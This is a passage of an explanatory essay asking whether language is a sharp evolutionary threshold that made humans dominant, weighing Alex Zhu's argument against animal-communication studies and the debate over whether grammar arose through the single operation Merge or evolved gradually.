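# Is language a sharp evolutionary threshold that makes its first holder dominant?

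## What is being claimed about language and dominance?

Language is an open-ended system of learned symbols that its users combine by rules to express and understand new messages. Humans are the only living species that has it, and the only species that has spread over the whole planet and decides the fate of most other large animals. Language seems the natural explanation for this position. But if language is so useful, it is puzzling that only one living species has it, when wings evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats.

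Jon-And, Jonsson and colleagues (2023) write in *Sequence representation as an early step in the evolution of language* that it is easy to explain why language evolved, because any social species would gain enormously from precise and flexible communication. For the same reason, it is harder to explain why other species lack language, and researchers often avoid the question. According to *Evolutionary ecology of language origins through confrontational scavenging*, researchers in the field agree on almost nothing except that human communication is more powerful than that of any other species.

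The linguist Derek Bickerton proposed a test for theories of how language evolved. As *How Language and Human Altruism Evolved Hand in Hand* presents it, a sound theory has to identify the selective pressures that produced language in one line of apes and not in the others. The obvious answers do poorly on this test. One is habitat, since human ancestors lived on the savannah while chimpanzees and bonobos stayed in the rainforest. But as *The evolution of language by sexual selection* points out, the difference in ability looks far too large for the difference in habitat. Another answer is that language was too remarkable a feat for other apes. The same work rejects this because evolution builds complicated things, such as eyes, in small steps. That rejection is too quick, because even if small steps can lead to language, any given lineage may be unlikely to take them.

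### A threshold and a winner

Alex Zhu gives a different answer in *How special are human brains among animal brains?*, an essay of 1 April 2020 written for a series on forecasting artificial intelligence. In the series' opening post, *My current framework for thinking about AGI timelines*, Zhu disclaimed expertise in any of the subjects involved. The essay is still useful because it states the whole explanation in a few sentences.

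Zhu starts from the idea that human ancestors without language were not much cleverer than chimpanzees, crows or dolphins. Zhu uses Neanderthals as a stand-in for these ancestors, but concedes that the evidence that Neanderthals lacked language is weak. In Zhu's account, humans underwent a "phase transition" when they mastered language. The term comes from physics and describes changes such as freezing, where a slight drop in temperature turns a liquid into a solid. Individuals could now think arbitrarily complex thoughts. Communities could pass on knowledge and techniques accurately enough for them to build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent, which anthropologists call cumulative culture.

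Zhu suggests as "one possibility" that the first species to master language very probably becomes dominant "extremely quickly". The evidence is that farming began within 50,000 years of behavioural modernity, the archaeologists' name for the stage at which people made art, ornaments and varied tools much as recent hunter-gatherers do. That is some 2,000 human generations, and less than one per cent of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Zhu concludes that because there can be only one dominant species at a time, we should not expect to see a second species with language, and humans just happen to have mastered it first. This argument relies on an anthropic selection effect, a bias in what we observe that arises because observers exist only where certain conditions hold.

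All of this matters only if language is fairly easy to evolve, because if it is very hard, its rarity needs no special explanation. Zhu thinks the case that it is hard is not strong, and cites the chimpanzee Washoe, the gorilla Koko and the parrot Alex, who learned simple symbols that their species never evolved to use. Zhu also cites GPT-2, a 2019 computer program that learned much of the form of English by a general learning method. Zhu mentions two other reasons why language might be rare. A species may first need a certain level of general intelligence, or it may need an unusual degree of trust, because words take little effort to produce and listeners who expect lies do best to ignore them.

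Jon-And and colleagues propose another reason why language is rare, and support it with a calculation. Grammar requires a memory for the order in which things occur, but using such a memory gives an animal more to learn. An animal that can perceive *n* different stimuli and reacts only to the latest one has *n* situations to learn about. If it takes the last *ℓ* stimuli into account, in order, it has up to *n*^*ℓ*. In their model, an animal with 10,000 learning experiences does better by attending to the last two stimuli than to the last one only if its world contains fewer than 20 kinds of stimulus. In a simulated world of 500 kinds, learners who used only the latest stimulus responded well to about 75 per cent of sequences after some 5,000 trials, while learners who used two needed more than 80,000 trials to do as well. Language could therefore greatly benefit a species that has it, even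 though the first step towards it is a disadvantage for nearly every other species. The argument depends on the claim that other animals lack an exact memory for order, which its proponents call tentative. If the claim holds, the argument explains why language is rare without appealing to dominance or to observers.

### Five claims in one

Zhu's explanation runs together several claims, each of which could be true while the others are false:

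1. The advantage a species gets from linguistic ability rises abruptly at some level of that ability.
2. The crossing of that level was fast in evolutionary time, and so was the rise to dominance that followed.
3. Language, and not something else, produced human dominance.
4. The first species with language shuts out a second, or outpaces it.
5. Observers who wonder about all this should expect to belong to the first species with language.

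Even if the advantage is abrupt, a lineage can take a million years to reach the point where it begins. A fast crossing would not show that language caused the dominance either. A Scientific American article on human uniqueness gives the common view: other animals are stronger and faster and have keener senses, so human dominance must come from the mind, but it is "devilishly complicated" to determine which mental traits made the difference. There are many candidates. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* lists collaboration, cultural learning, complex tools and even pointing among the traits that appear to be specific to humans. *The language faculty that wasn't* reverses Zhu's order of events, arguing that humans are special because of cognitive and social abilities that evolved before language and allowed people to build languages together over many generations.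 On that view, language might still have been necessary for dominance, but it would be one product of the decisive change.

The claim that the first species with language shuts out a second also needs its own support. Even if only one species can be dominant, more than one might be able to talk. People keep parrots because they imitate speech, and researchers have spent years trying to teach signs to apes. A weak newcomer with a simple language would probably attract more curiosity than fear today, whatever happened to the extinct hominins that competed with our ancestors for the same food and land. Another reason no second species has appeared is that humans have not had language for long. If language-using species arise only once in many millions of years, a second would be unlikely to appear within a few hundred thousand years of the first. But this explanation assumes that language rarely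 evolves, an assumption Zhu's argument was meant to avoid.

The claim about observers does not depend on language having brought any power. Only a creature with language can ask why it has language, so anyone who asks will find at least one species that has it. Humans should therefore be less surprised that they have language, and more careful about inferring from this that language was likely to evolve. The claim does not explain what kept the other apes from evolving language too.

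### What a species must have to have language

*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, an essay on why higher intelligence is rare, divides "mastery of language" into three parts: a large vocabulary; a syntax that is compositional, hierarchical and recursive; and the need for each individual to learn the whole system from scratch. Speech is not required, since signs, taps or whistles would do if they provided enough distinct symbols.

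The symbols are learned and mostly arbitrary. The sound of "dog" doesn't resemble a dog, and a child has to learn the connection from other people. Symbols also let speakers refer to absent things, such as yesterday's hunt or a river two days' walk away, an ability linguists call displacement. Compositionality means that the meaning of a combination depends on what its parts mean and how they are joined, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same words to report different events. It also makes language productive, so someone who hears the word "quoll" for the first time can immediately say that a quoll bit the neighbour. Recursion means placing a phrase inside another of the same kind, without fixed limit, as in "my neighbour's sister's dog".

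These components need not have arrived together. Many researchers suppose that language was preceded by a protolanguage, which had learned words but little or no grammar. Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025), in *What enables human language?*, treat language as a combination of physical, cognitive, social and cultural capacities, each with its own evolutionary history. For instance, the ability to learn new sounds by ear is very limited in other primates but has emerged in some birds, bats, elephants, whales and seals. Arnon and colleagues call accounts that rest on one decisive factor, such as a single mutation, "untenable in light of modern biology".

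This counts against a single cause for language, but a sudden effect could still have had many causes. An engine's parts may be made over many years, but it only starts once the last one is fitted. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga (2008) also describes a "phase shift" between other animals and humans, but he attributes it to "many things changing in our brains and minds", while Zhu attributes it to language.

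### Three meanings of "sharp"

A sharp threshold is a point at which a small change in an underlying ability causes a very large change in what it achieves. People discussing language also use "sharp" to describe a wide gap between species alive today or a sudden jump in ability within one lineage. These three meanings are easy to confuse, and an example with invented numbers shows why they should be kept separate.

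Suppose a line of apes gains one point of linguistic ability every 100,000 years for six million years, while its sister line stays at zero. If every species in between has died out, a naturalist today would find only one species with 60 points and another with none. The gap would be enormous even though no generation was noticeably better at language than its parents.

The example doesn't specify how much each point helped. Perhaps every point brought the same small benefit, and only the result was sharp. Or perhaps the first 50 points brought little benefit and the next five allowed people to keep techniques that earlier generations kept losing. Success would then rise steeply while ability kept rising at its old pace, which would be a sharp threshold in the proper sense. Ability can also jump without much gain in success. A mutation that gave one child a gift for grammar would be a jump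 in ability, but it would help the child little among companions who lacked it.

Zhu's explanation depends on the steep curve of benefit. Only the gap is directly observable, and such a gap would exist whether or not the curve was steep, as long as the intermediate species were gone.

### The time available

Hominins are the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees and bonobos. The main dates, all of them approximate, are these:

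| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 million | The human line separates from the line of chimpanzees and bonobos |
| 2 to 3 million | The genus *Homo* appears |
| 1.8 million | *Homo erectus* is present |
| 600,000 | The last common ancestor of modern humans, Neanderthals and Denisovans lives |
| 300,000 | The earliest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* date from this time |
| A few tens of thousands | Neanderthals and Denisovans die out |
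| 12,000 | Farming begins |

Researchers disagree about where language belongs in this table. Arnon and colleagues report that the common view used to be that language arose only in *Homo sapiens*, within the past 50,000 to 150,000 years, but that current data make a history of hundreds of thousands of years, perhaps millions, more plausible. They allow that the complete system may be recent even if its parts are old.

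How quickly dominance followed language depends heavily on when language arose. Zhu's 50,000 years run from behavioural modernity to farming, so they measure the effect of language only if language arrived with behavioural modernity. If the common ancestor of modern humans, Neanderthals and Denisovans already had language 600,000 years ago, farming took nearly twelve times as long to follow, and Neanderthals and Denisovans probably inherited language without becoming dominant. That delay is only a tenth of hominin history, so it could still be called fast, but it would no longer look like the immediate effect of a threshold.

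### What dominance means

The delay also depends on what counts as dominance. A workable definition is a species' power over the range, numbers and survival of other species. Indicators include how much of the planet the species occupies, how many individuals it has, their combined weight (biomass), how much of the land and its plant growth it uses, and how many other species it has driven to extinction, displaced or domesticated.

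A species can be dominant by some indicators and not by others. Ants live almost everywhere and are extremely numerous, and many other species have adapted to them, yet hardly anyone would say that ants determine the fate of large animals. Dominance is easiest to compare between species that compete for the same way of life, as *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals probably did, and harder to compare between species as different as humans and ants.

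The date at which humans became dominant depends on the indicator. Hunter-gatherers had reached every continent except Antarctica before anyone farmed, so humans already had an exceptional range. Their numbers and biomass were not yet exceptional, and increased greatly only with farming and what followed it. Zhu in effect uses this later date, treating human dominance as "unquestionable" from farming onwards. Judged by range, dominance came sooner after language, whenever language began, but was of a much weaker kind.

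## How close do other animals come to language?

No other living species has full language, but many have abilities that resemble one of its components. Researchers have looked for these abilities by teaching animals and by recording them in the wild. Teaching can bring out an ability that a species never uses on its own, but trainers may unknowingly give hints. Recordings in the wild avoid that problem, but researchers have to infer what the calls mean.

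### Learning symbols

In 1966 the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising Washoe, a young chimpanzee, in Nevada and teaching her signs from American Sign Language. Earlier attempts to teach apes to speak had produced only a few hoarse words. Washoe learned about 130 signs in a little over four years. Animals easily pick up hints from people. The horse Clever Hans, famous in Berlin before the First World War, seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his questioner's posture to know when to stop tapping. To rule out such hints, the Gardners showed Washoe pictures that the person reading her signs could not see.

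The evidence is much weaker for Koko, a gorilla whom Francine Patterson began teaching to sign in 1972. Patterson claimed that Koko knew about 1,000 signs and could joke, rhyme and lie. Critics objected that Patterson and her staff decided what each sign meant, treated wrong answers as mischief, and never released full records of Koko's signing. The last objection is the most serious, because a gorilla that signs all day will sometimes combine two signs aptly, and only a complete count can show whether this happens more often than chance would predict.

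Irene Pepperberg taught the parrot Alex to use spoken English words, working with him for thirty years until his death in 2007. In one test Alex saw a tray of orange wood, purple wood, orange chalk and purple chalk, and had to say how many pieces of purple wood there were. He was right about four times in five. He had to use both words, because either one alone would have picked out the wrong group. Dogs can also learn many words, and a border collie named Chaser learned the names of more than 1,000 toys.

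So the ability to connect an arbitrary symbol with a thing is fairly common, at least when people do the teaching, but it is harder to find in the wild. According to CARTA's *Primary Language Acquisition*, an entry in a research centre's catalogue of human traits, wild apes show little sign of learning their calls or gestures, and taught animals have generally not used their symbols naturally with one another. Washoe's adopted son Loulis is a partial exception. He learned several dozen signs while his human keepers avoided nearly all signing in front of him. But the chimpanzees did not build a larger system.

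Honeybees show that referring to absent things does not require learned words. A returning bee's dance indicates the direction and distance of food that the other bees cannot see. But the dance is mostly inborn and covers very few subjects. It is unclear how far ape calls bring absent things to mind. Lahiff, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls*, report that the one bonobo they tested formed a mental representation of an object when it heard other bonobos' alarm calls, but not when it heard their food calls.

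### Putting symbols together

Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have been making a new compound, like "waterfowl", or she might have named the water and then the bird. It's impossible to tell which from a single anecdote, so Herbert Terrace set out to collect every combination made by one chimpanzee, which he named Nim Chimpsky after the linguist Noam Chomsky.

Terrace and three colleagues published their analysis of more than 19,000 of Nim's combinations in 1979. The written lists looked promising at first because Nim tended to put certain signs, such as "more", in a particular position, and simple habits of position did not seem to explain this. But videotapes of the lessons showed that the teacher had usually signed just before Nim did, and that about two fifths of Nim's utterances repeated all or part of what the teacher had signed. The lists didn't show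 this because they recorded only Nim's signs. The average length of Nim's utterances also stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs, while children's sentences lengthen quickly. His longest utterance had 16 signs but only five different ones: give, orange, me, eat and you.

Defenders of the other projects replied that Nim was a poor test, since he had about 60 teachers and took many of his lessons in a bare room. But Terrace's team found similar patterns in films of other signing apes, including Washoe. Their analysis shows that lists of sign combinations are poor evidence of grammar when nobody has recorded what prompted the signs, though it doesn't prove that apes cannot learn grammar.

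The chimpanzee Lana pressed keys marked with symbols called lexigrams. *Overlooked evidence for semantic compositionality and signal reduction in wild chimpanzees* presents her as a clear case of an ape that both understood and produced compositional messages. However, Claudia Thompson and Russell Church had argued in 1980 that two simpler habits could explain most of what she produced. She could have learned which of a few stock sequences worked in which situation, then filled the open slot with the symbol for whatever she wanted. Filling a slot is still a small step towards grammar, but Lana would not have needed to know what the rest of the sequence meant.

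The best evidence from a taught ape concerns comprehension. The bonobo Kanzi picked up lexigrams as an infant, while Sue Savage-Rumbaugh's team was trying to teach his adoptive mother. When he was eight, the team gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for him to have guessed what to do from habit. In the stricter trials, the speaker was out of sight and the people near Kanzi wore headphones so they couldn't help. He carried out about 72 per cent of the requests correctly, compared with about 66 per cent for Alia, a two-year-old girl given the same requests.

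Some requests differed only in word order. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* gives the example of putting oil in a tomato and putting a tomato in oil. Kanzi could tell these apart, which is evidence that he was sensitive to how words are joined. But when the linguist Robert Truswell went back to the data, he found that Kanzi did badly on requests that joined two objects with "and", such as fetching the milk and the dog. Kanzi succeeded on only about 22 per cent of these, against 68 per cent for Alia, and typically dealt with one object and ignored the other. To understand such a request, a listener has to treat "the milk and the dog" as one unit inside a larger one. Kanzi seems to have understood sentences as ordered strings of words without grouping the words into phrases. These results also come from only one bonobo, who had a very unusual upbringing.

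### How researchers read bonobo calls

In 2025, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend made the boldest recent claim about wild animals when they reported extensive compositionality in bonobo calls. The claim depends on a distinction linguists make between trivial and nontrivial compositionality. In trivial compositionality, each part contributes its meaning separately, so a French dentist who plays chess is also a French chess player. Compositionality is nontrivial when one part modifies another. For example, a bad dentist who plays chess may play it well, because "bad" applies only to the dentistry.

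As Mélissa Berthet explains in ScienceAlert's *Bonobo communication reveals a stunning kinship to human speech*, the team assumed that a call's meaning shows up in the circumstances in which bonobos make it. The analysis had several steps:

1. Berthet recorded bonobos in the Kokolopori reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For each call she filled in a checklist of more than 300 items, such as whether the caller was feeding, whether another group was near, and what the caller and its audience did in the next two minutes.
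2. A statistical method condensed the checklists into a map on which calls made in similar circumstances lay close together. According to Scientific American's *Bonobos' Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, the map had five dimensions.
3. The average position of all recordings of a call stood for its meaning. The team glossed the peep as "I would like to…" and the whistle as "let's stay together".
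4. The team then tested each combination of two calls for compositionality. The two calls had to differ in meaning, the combination had to differ from both, and its meaning had to derive from theirs, which the team judged by its position on the map relative to its parts.
5. If a combination passed, the team checked whether its position matched the sum of its parts. If it did not, they counted it as nontrivial.

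Four combinations passed, and three counted as nontrivial. Each of the seven single calls appeared in at least one of the four. Bonobos use a peep followed by a whistle in tense moments, such as sex or displays of dominance. They seem to use a high hoot followed by a low hoot as a plea for help.

The map doesn't show why a combination lies where it does. Shane Steinert-Threlkeld, a computational linguist, suggested to Scientific American that the nontrivial combinations might be idioms, like "break a leg", though Berthet's team thinks this unlikely because each combination's position is still related to those of its parts. Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, objects more generally that if each combination has its own relation to its parts, a bonobo could simply memorise them. In English, one rule covers "bad dentist", "bad driver" and any other such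 phrase, but Berthet's team found no rule that covers even its four combinations.

The statistics are also in dispute. Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, ran the procedure on random data in which calls had no connection with circumstances. It still produced at least one significant relationship in 34.5 per cent of the trials, and in 84.3 per cent when they kept the gaps in the original checklists. They also shuffled the call names among the real recordings 10,000 times and rebuilt the map each time. In about 26 per cent of the shuffled versions, the calls were at least as well separated as in the real map. They conclude that the original study offers no statistically significant evidence of compositionality.

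This is a serious criticism, but it doesn't show that bonobo combinations are meaningless. The random trials counted any single significant comparison as a false alarm, while Berthet's team reported four combinations that met several criteria. The shuffling test checked for any difference in circumstances among the 26 types of call and combination. Taken at face value, its result would also count against single calls differing in meaning, and few primatologists doubt that they do. More likely, the data are too sparse for the method, since Wartel and colleagues note that each combination rests on only 5 to 18 recordings, spread over 336 checklist items. Three of the critics, Lind, Jon-And and Jonsson, also have a stake in the result because they argue that other animals lack an exact memory for order. Their calculations should still be judged on their merits. For now, the bonobo result is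 an interesting claim that needs a second, larger sample.

### Chimpanzees, monkeys and tits

Chimpanzees provide a larger sample. *Versatile use of chimpanzee call combinations promotes meaning expansion* (Girard-Buttoz, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) covers 53 wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire. It compares the situations in which the animals made 3,589 single calls with those in which they made 734 two-call combinations. The combinations were of 16 types, each recorded from at least ten individuals.

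They found that combining calls could change their meaning in several ways. Chimpanzees mostly make the "hoo" call while feeding, travelling or resting, and the "pant" when approaching, playing or being friendly. Chimpanzees make the hoo followed by the pant almost only at their nests, so the pair resembles an idiom. Adding a scream to a panted hoo seems to narrow its use to travelling and meeting up with others. The order of the calls also mattered for some pairs. But two of the 16 combinations did not differ in meaning from one of their single calls, and three more did not clearly fit any pattern. Klinedinst points out that each of the two proposed kinds of compositional rule has only one unambiguous example.

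In the Taï study, researchers inferred meaning from what callers were doing, so the results cannot show what listeners understood. An earlier experiment in Uganda, described by Zimmer (2025) in the *New York Times*, did test listeners. Chimpanzees who met a fake snake often gave an alarm call followed by a call that summons others. When the researchers played this pair through a loudspeaker, chimpanzees looked towards it for almost a minute, compared with a few seconds for either call alone. Some climbed a tree, as chimpanzees often do when snakes are nearby. The listeners responded differently to the pair than to either call alone, but a chimpanzee could understand from "danger" and "come here" that something dangerous needs attention, without any rule for joining the calls.

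The same problem affects the most careful experiments on birds. Japanese tits have an alert call, which researchers write as ABC, and a call that attracts other tits, written as D. The combination, ABC-D, brings tits to mob a predator. Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues found that tits respond much less when the order is reversed. Order therefore matters, but tits might have learned or inherited ABC-D as a single fixed signal, which they fail to recognise when it is jumbled.

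To test this, Suzuki's team made a combination that no tit had used. They replaced D with the equivalent call of the willow tit, another species that lives in the same flocks. Japanese tits responded to it much as they did to their own combination. If they had learned the foreign call from their neighbours, they must have joined two separately known parts. But Klinedinst notes that European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of American chickadees, which they have never met, so the Japanese tits may have responded to some inherited feature of such calls. Testing Japanese tits that have never lived with willow tits could settle this.

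The order of calls may matter in monkeys as well. *Call combination order and iterations may shift meaning*, a 2026 study of 1,751 utterances by sooty mangabeys, reports that females give a grunt followed by a twitter mostly when feeding, but a twitter followed by a grunt mostly when being friendly to infants. If the finding holds, apes are not the only animals that combine calls outside emergencies.

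### Structure in whale song

Whales are better than apes at learning complex sequences of sounds from one another. Humpback songs change over the years as whales copy them. In *Whale song follows the same pattern as human language*, Allen, Garland and colleagues searched eight years of recordings from New Caledonia for units resembling words. They borrowed the method from research on infants, who hear speech without pauses between words. In "pretty baby", the syllable "pre" is often followed by "ty", but many different syllables can follow "ty". Infants can use such dips in predictability to find the boundaries between words.

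When the team cut up the songs at the same kind of dip, the resulting units followed Zipf's law. In a language that follows this law, the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. In general, an item's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is its frequency rank.

Zipf's law describes how often units occur, not what they mean, and people can produce this kind of pattern without communicating. In *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language*, participants in a memory game copied meaningless sequences, and each person's copy became the next person's model. Recurring units with a similarly skewed distribution emerged. *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning* reports that more common units in such sequences also tended to be shorter,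 and that this tendency was about as strong as in natural languages. House finch songs also fit a modified form of Zipf's law, according to *Language-like efficiency and structure in house finch song*.

The humpback result suggests that copying by learners with limited memories has shaped the song, as it has shaped language. The result is not evidence that the song has words or grammar. Allen and colleagues compare whale song to instrumental music and say they have no idea what, if anything, its segments mean to the whales.

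### Sperm whale codas

Sperm whales have attracted stronger claims. They exchange short series of clicks called codas. Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, analysed 8,719 codas and described four features that whales can combine freely: the rhythm of the clicks, their tempo, a gradual stretching or shortening from one coda to the next, and an occasional extra click. They call the result a phonetic alphabet, which allows a very large number of distinguishable codas. But these codas can convey a large number of messages only if whales attach different meanings to them.

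In *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of coda by the resonances of their clicks, which they compare to the vowels *a* and *i*. The sample was 3,948 codas from 15 whales, according to ScienceAlert's *Scientists Found Human Speech-Like Patterns in Sperm Whale Clicks*. The two kinds differ in typical length, and neighbouring codas influence each other, as neighbouring sounds do in speech. Luke Rendell, a biologist who has studied sperm whales for more than 30 years, rejects the comparison with vowels. He told Science News (*AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*) that there is no evidence the whales respond to the pattern, and that recording can add ripples absent from the original click.

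Even the idea that whales take turns in these exchanges is uncertain. Cordivari (2026), in *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, compared the public data with versions in which the timing of each whale's codas was random. Whales overlapped in about 25 per cent of successive pairs of codas, compared with about 16 per cent in the randomised versions. They took turns, starting within two seconds of the end of another whale's coda, in only 13.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 23.4 per cent expected by chance. The work is a single-author preprint, and the result assumes that the whales were within roughly 750 metres of one another, since sound takes time to travel. If it holds, the exchanges look more like a chorus than a conversation, though overlapping codas could still carry information.

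All these studies describe how whales build signals, which is like how English builds "tap", "pat" and "apt" from the same three sounds. Compositionality is about meaning, so nobody can test sperm whales for it until someone finds out what their codas mean.

### Recursion and memory for order

Some linguists regard recursion as the key feature of language, so experimenters have tested animals for it without using words. In 2006 Timothy Gentner and colleagues trained 11 starlings on strings of two kinds of starling sound, rattles (A) and warbles (B). The birds had to distinguish the pattern AABB from ABAB. A recursive rule can produce AABB by inserting one AB inside another. Nine birds learned the task after 10,000 to 50,000 trials and could apply what they had learned to longer strings.

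But a bird can get this right without recursion. It could compare the number of rattles with the number of warbles, or listen for a warble followed by a rattle, which occurs in ABAB but never in AABB. In 2009 Caroline van Heijningen and colleagues gave zebra finches a similar task, checked which features each bird was using, and found that simple rules like these explained the results.

A better test uses items that belong in pairs, as brackets do. In the sequence ( [ ] ), the square brackets form a pair inside the round pair. Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues (2020) trained people and three rhesus monkeys to touch brackets on a screen in nested order, then gave them new combinations. Children and adults produced nested orders spontaneously, but the monkeys did so only after extra training. In 2022 Diana Liao and colleagues reported that two carrion crows performed about as well as the children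 and better than the monkeys.

Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot have a simpler explanation for the crows' results. Suppose a crow has learned to touch opening brackets before closing ones, and to follow each opening bracket with its partner. Given two pairs, it touches "(" and then "[". The most recent bracket, "[", prompts it to touch "]", which leaves only ")". The crow has produced a nested sequence without any idea of a pair inside a pair. Rey and Fagot had earlier found that baboons trained only on separate pairs of shapes tended to produce nested orders. These experiments show that animals can learn dependencies between items that are not next to each other. But short nested sequences are not enough to show that the animals use a rule that can apply to its own output.

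Other animals may struggle even to remember the order of stimuli, which is simpler than recursion. Johan Lind and colleagues (2023) tested whether bonobos could distinguish two stimuli shown in one order from the same two in the other order. The bonobos had not learned the difference after more than 2,000 trials, while people solved the task almost immediately. This supports Lind, Jon-And and Jonsson's theory that other animals lack an exact memory for order. Kanzi's success with reversed requests is evidence that an ape raised around speech can have at least some memory for order. The tits' response to call order is weaker evidence against the theory, because they could have evolved a sensitivity to one important signal without a general memory for sequences.

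Animals may also be able to combine ideas better than they combine signals. Dautriche, Buccola and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for compositionality in baboons (Papio papio)*, found that baboons could learn to associate a cue such as a blue patch with everything that was not blue. In effect, they combined "not" with "blue". Researchers have found nothing similar in baboon calls.

### A slope, steps or a gap?

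The clearest evidence of compositionality is that a listener understands a new combination at once because it knows the parts. Kanzi did this with spoken English, and the Japanese tits may have done it with a borrowed call. But nobody has found an animal communication system that keeps gaining learned words and has rules that immediately apply to each new one. Girard-Buttoz and colleagues note that researchers have not yet identified hierarchical structure, with units inside larger units, in any animal's vocal sequences. No animal taught to use symbols has reliably used them to describe what happened and who did what to whom.

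Apes are our closest relatives, but other animals come nearer to language in some components. Humpbacks and songbirds learn complicated sequences of sounds, which apes hardly do at all. A parrot can answer questions in spoken words, and the best experimental evidence for a meaningful order of calls comes from a small bird. Apes learn symbols well from people but rarely use them for much except requests. The components therefore look more like separate abilities that evolved in different lineages for different reasons than like points on a single slope. Each ability varies in degree, from a few symbols to a thousand, or from single calls to pairs. But no living species has a system in the wide gap between these partial systems and open-ended language.

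The bonobo dispute also bears on whether language is a threshold. Simon Townsend, one of the study's authors, argues in the University of Zurich's *Bonobos Combine Calls in Similar Ways to Human Language* that our ancestors were already using compositionality extensively at least 7 million years ago. If so, the lines leading to chimpanzees and bonobos have had it ever since without becoming dominant or developing anything like a full language. Simple compositionality could still be necessary for a takeoff, but it would not be sufficient.

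## Did grammar have to appear in a single step?

One influential group of linguists thinks there could be no intermediate stage between the partial abilities of other animals and open-ended language. In their view, a single mental operation makes language open-ended, and a creature either has that operation or lacks it, so one mutation probably supplied it. If they are right, linguistic ability jumped, and that jump is the obvious starting point for a sudden rise to dominance. If grammar could develop in stages, the ability may have grown slowly, and any sharp threshold must lie in what its holders achieved with it.

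### One operation

*The Faculty of Language* (Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch, 2002) distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of language. The broad sense includes hearing, control of the mouth or hands, and concepts of the world, much of which other animals share. The narrow sense covers only the mental system that joins words into sentences. The paper proposes that this system consists of little more than recursion and is the only part of language unique to humans.

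With recursion, there is no longest sentence, because anyone can lengthen a sentence by putting "Mary thinks that" in front of it. Hauser and colleagues compared sentences to the counting numbers, since a sentence can have six words or seven but not six and a half, and the series never ends. They doubted that minor changes to an animal's call system could produce such a series. But they did not conclude that recursion arose suddenly, because a trait that no living relative shares can still have evolved gradually. They also allowed that recursion might first have served another purpose, such as navigation or counting.

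Chomsky reduces the combining system to one operation, Merge, which takes two elements and forms a set containing both. The result can then serve as an element in the next round. "Cats know that dogs bark" takes four rounds:

1. {dogs, bark}
2. {that, {dogs, bark}}
3. {know, {that, {dogs, bark}}}
4. {cats, {know, {that, {dogs, bark}}}}

Three more rounds, adding *that*, *think* and *mice*, give "mice think that cats know that dogs bark". A sentence of *n* words built this way takes *n* − 1 rounds, and each uses the same kind of operation. The brackets also show which words belong together. The bonobo Kanzi seemed to lack this grouping when he fetched only one of two objects whose names were joined by "and".

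Merge can also reuse something from inside a structure. In *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014) give the example "guess what boys eat". Listeners understand *what* as the thing eaten, although it comes before *boys*. On their analysis, Merge builds {boys, {eat, what}} and then joins a copy of *what* to the whole, giving {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. Speakers normally pronounce only the first copy. Linguists call this displacement too, but it is unrelated to the displacement that means talking about absent things.

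Bolhuis and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that Merge arrived suddenly. No other species has a simpler version of it, and objects that look symbolic appear late in the archaeological record. Children of any ancestry can also learn any language, so the capacity does not seem to have changed since human populations separated. But this uniformity is weak evidence that the capacity evolved quickly, because one that took a million years to evolve would be just as uniform today if it was complete before the populations separated. Bolhuis and colleagues describe their thesis as "far from being established".

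Robert Berwick and Chomsky went further in their 2016 book *Why Only Us*. A species that can join two words but cannot reuse the result has a finite number of messages, while one that can reuse it has infinitely many, and they see no halfway point. *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, by Martins and Boeckx, quotes them as writing that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". According to The New York Review of Books, they attribute Merge to a "minor mutation" in one early modern human in East Africa some 80,000 years ago. In their account, Merge first produced an inner language of thought, which people connected to speech only later.

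### Grammars in between

In 1990, Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued instead that grammar evolved gradually. They said that grammar has many parts that work together to convey messages, and that natural selection is the only known process that builds anything so complex. On this view, partial grammars must have been useful before full grammar existed.

Pinker and Jackendoff applied the argument to the recursion hypothesis in 2005. They described language as a mixture of traits inherited from earlier primates, traits that evolution modified and traits that it added. Many special features of language, such as its sound patterns and word endings, have little to do with recursion. Jackendoff and Pinker (2005) added that recursion also occurs in vision, so it cannot be the only development that gave humans language. For example, a person can see a pane as part of a window, the window as part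 of a row, and the row as part of a wall. This doesn't rule out a late step, though, because the new development might have been applying recursion to words.

Parker argues in *Evolving the Narrow Language Faculty* that recursion may not be necessary for human communication, which is a more damaging objection to any theory of dominance. "My sister's dog bit the man who sold it" nests one phrase inside another, but a speaker could convey much the same in pieces: "Sister has dog. Man sold dog. Dog bit man." People could plan a hunt or teach a technique this way, though more slowly. Most of language's practical power might therefore have come before unlimited nesting.

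Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky replied that many of the critics' examples were irrelevant to their original paper, and asked for less "adaptive storytelling". Proposals about early grammars can be criticized as storytelling, since nobody has recorded an early grammar. But they can show whether useful intermediate systems are conceivable, which is the question here.

In Derek Bickerton's version of protolanguage, people put words in any order and left out whatever listeners could guess. He saw something like it in toddlers' speech, in the signing of apes and in pidgins, the makeshift languages of people with no language in common. He originally thought full grammar followed abruptly. Ray Jackendoff proposed several smaller steps. In his scheme, speakers first used word order to show who did what, for instance by naming the actor first. Phrases came later, along with words for abstract relations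 and endings that mark tense or number.

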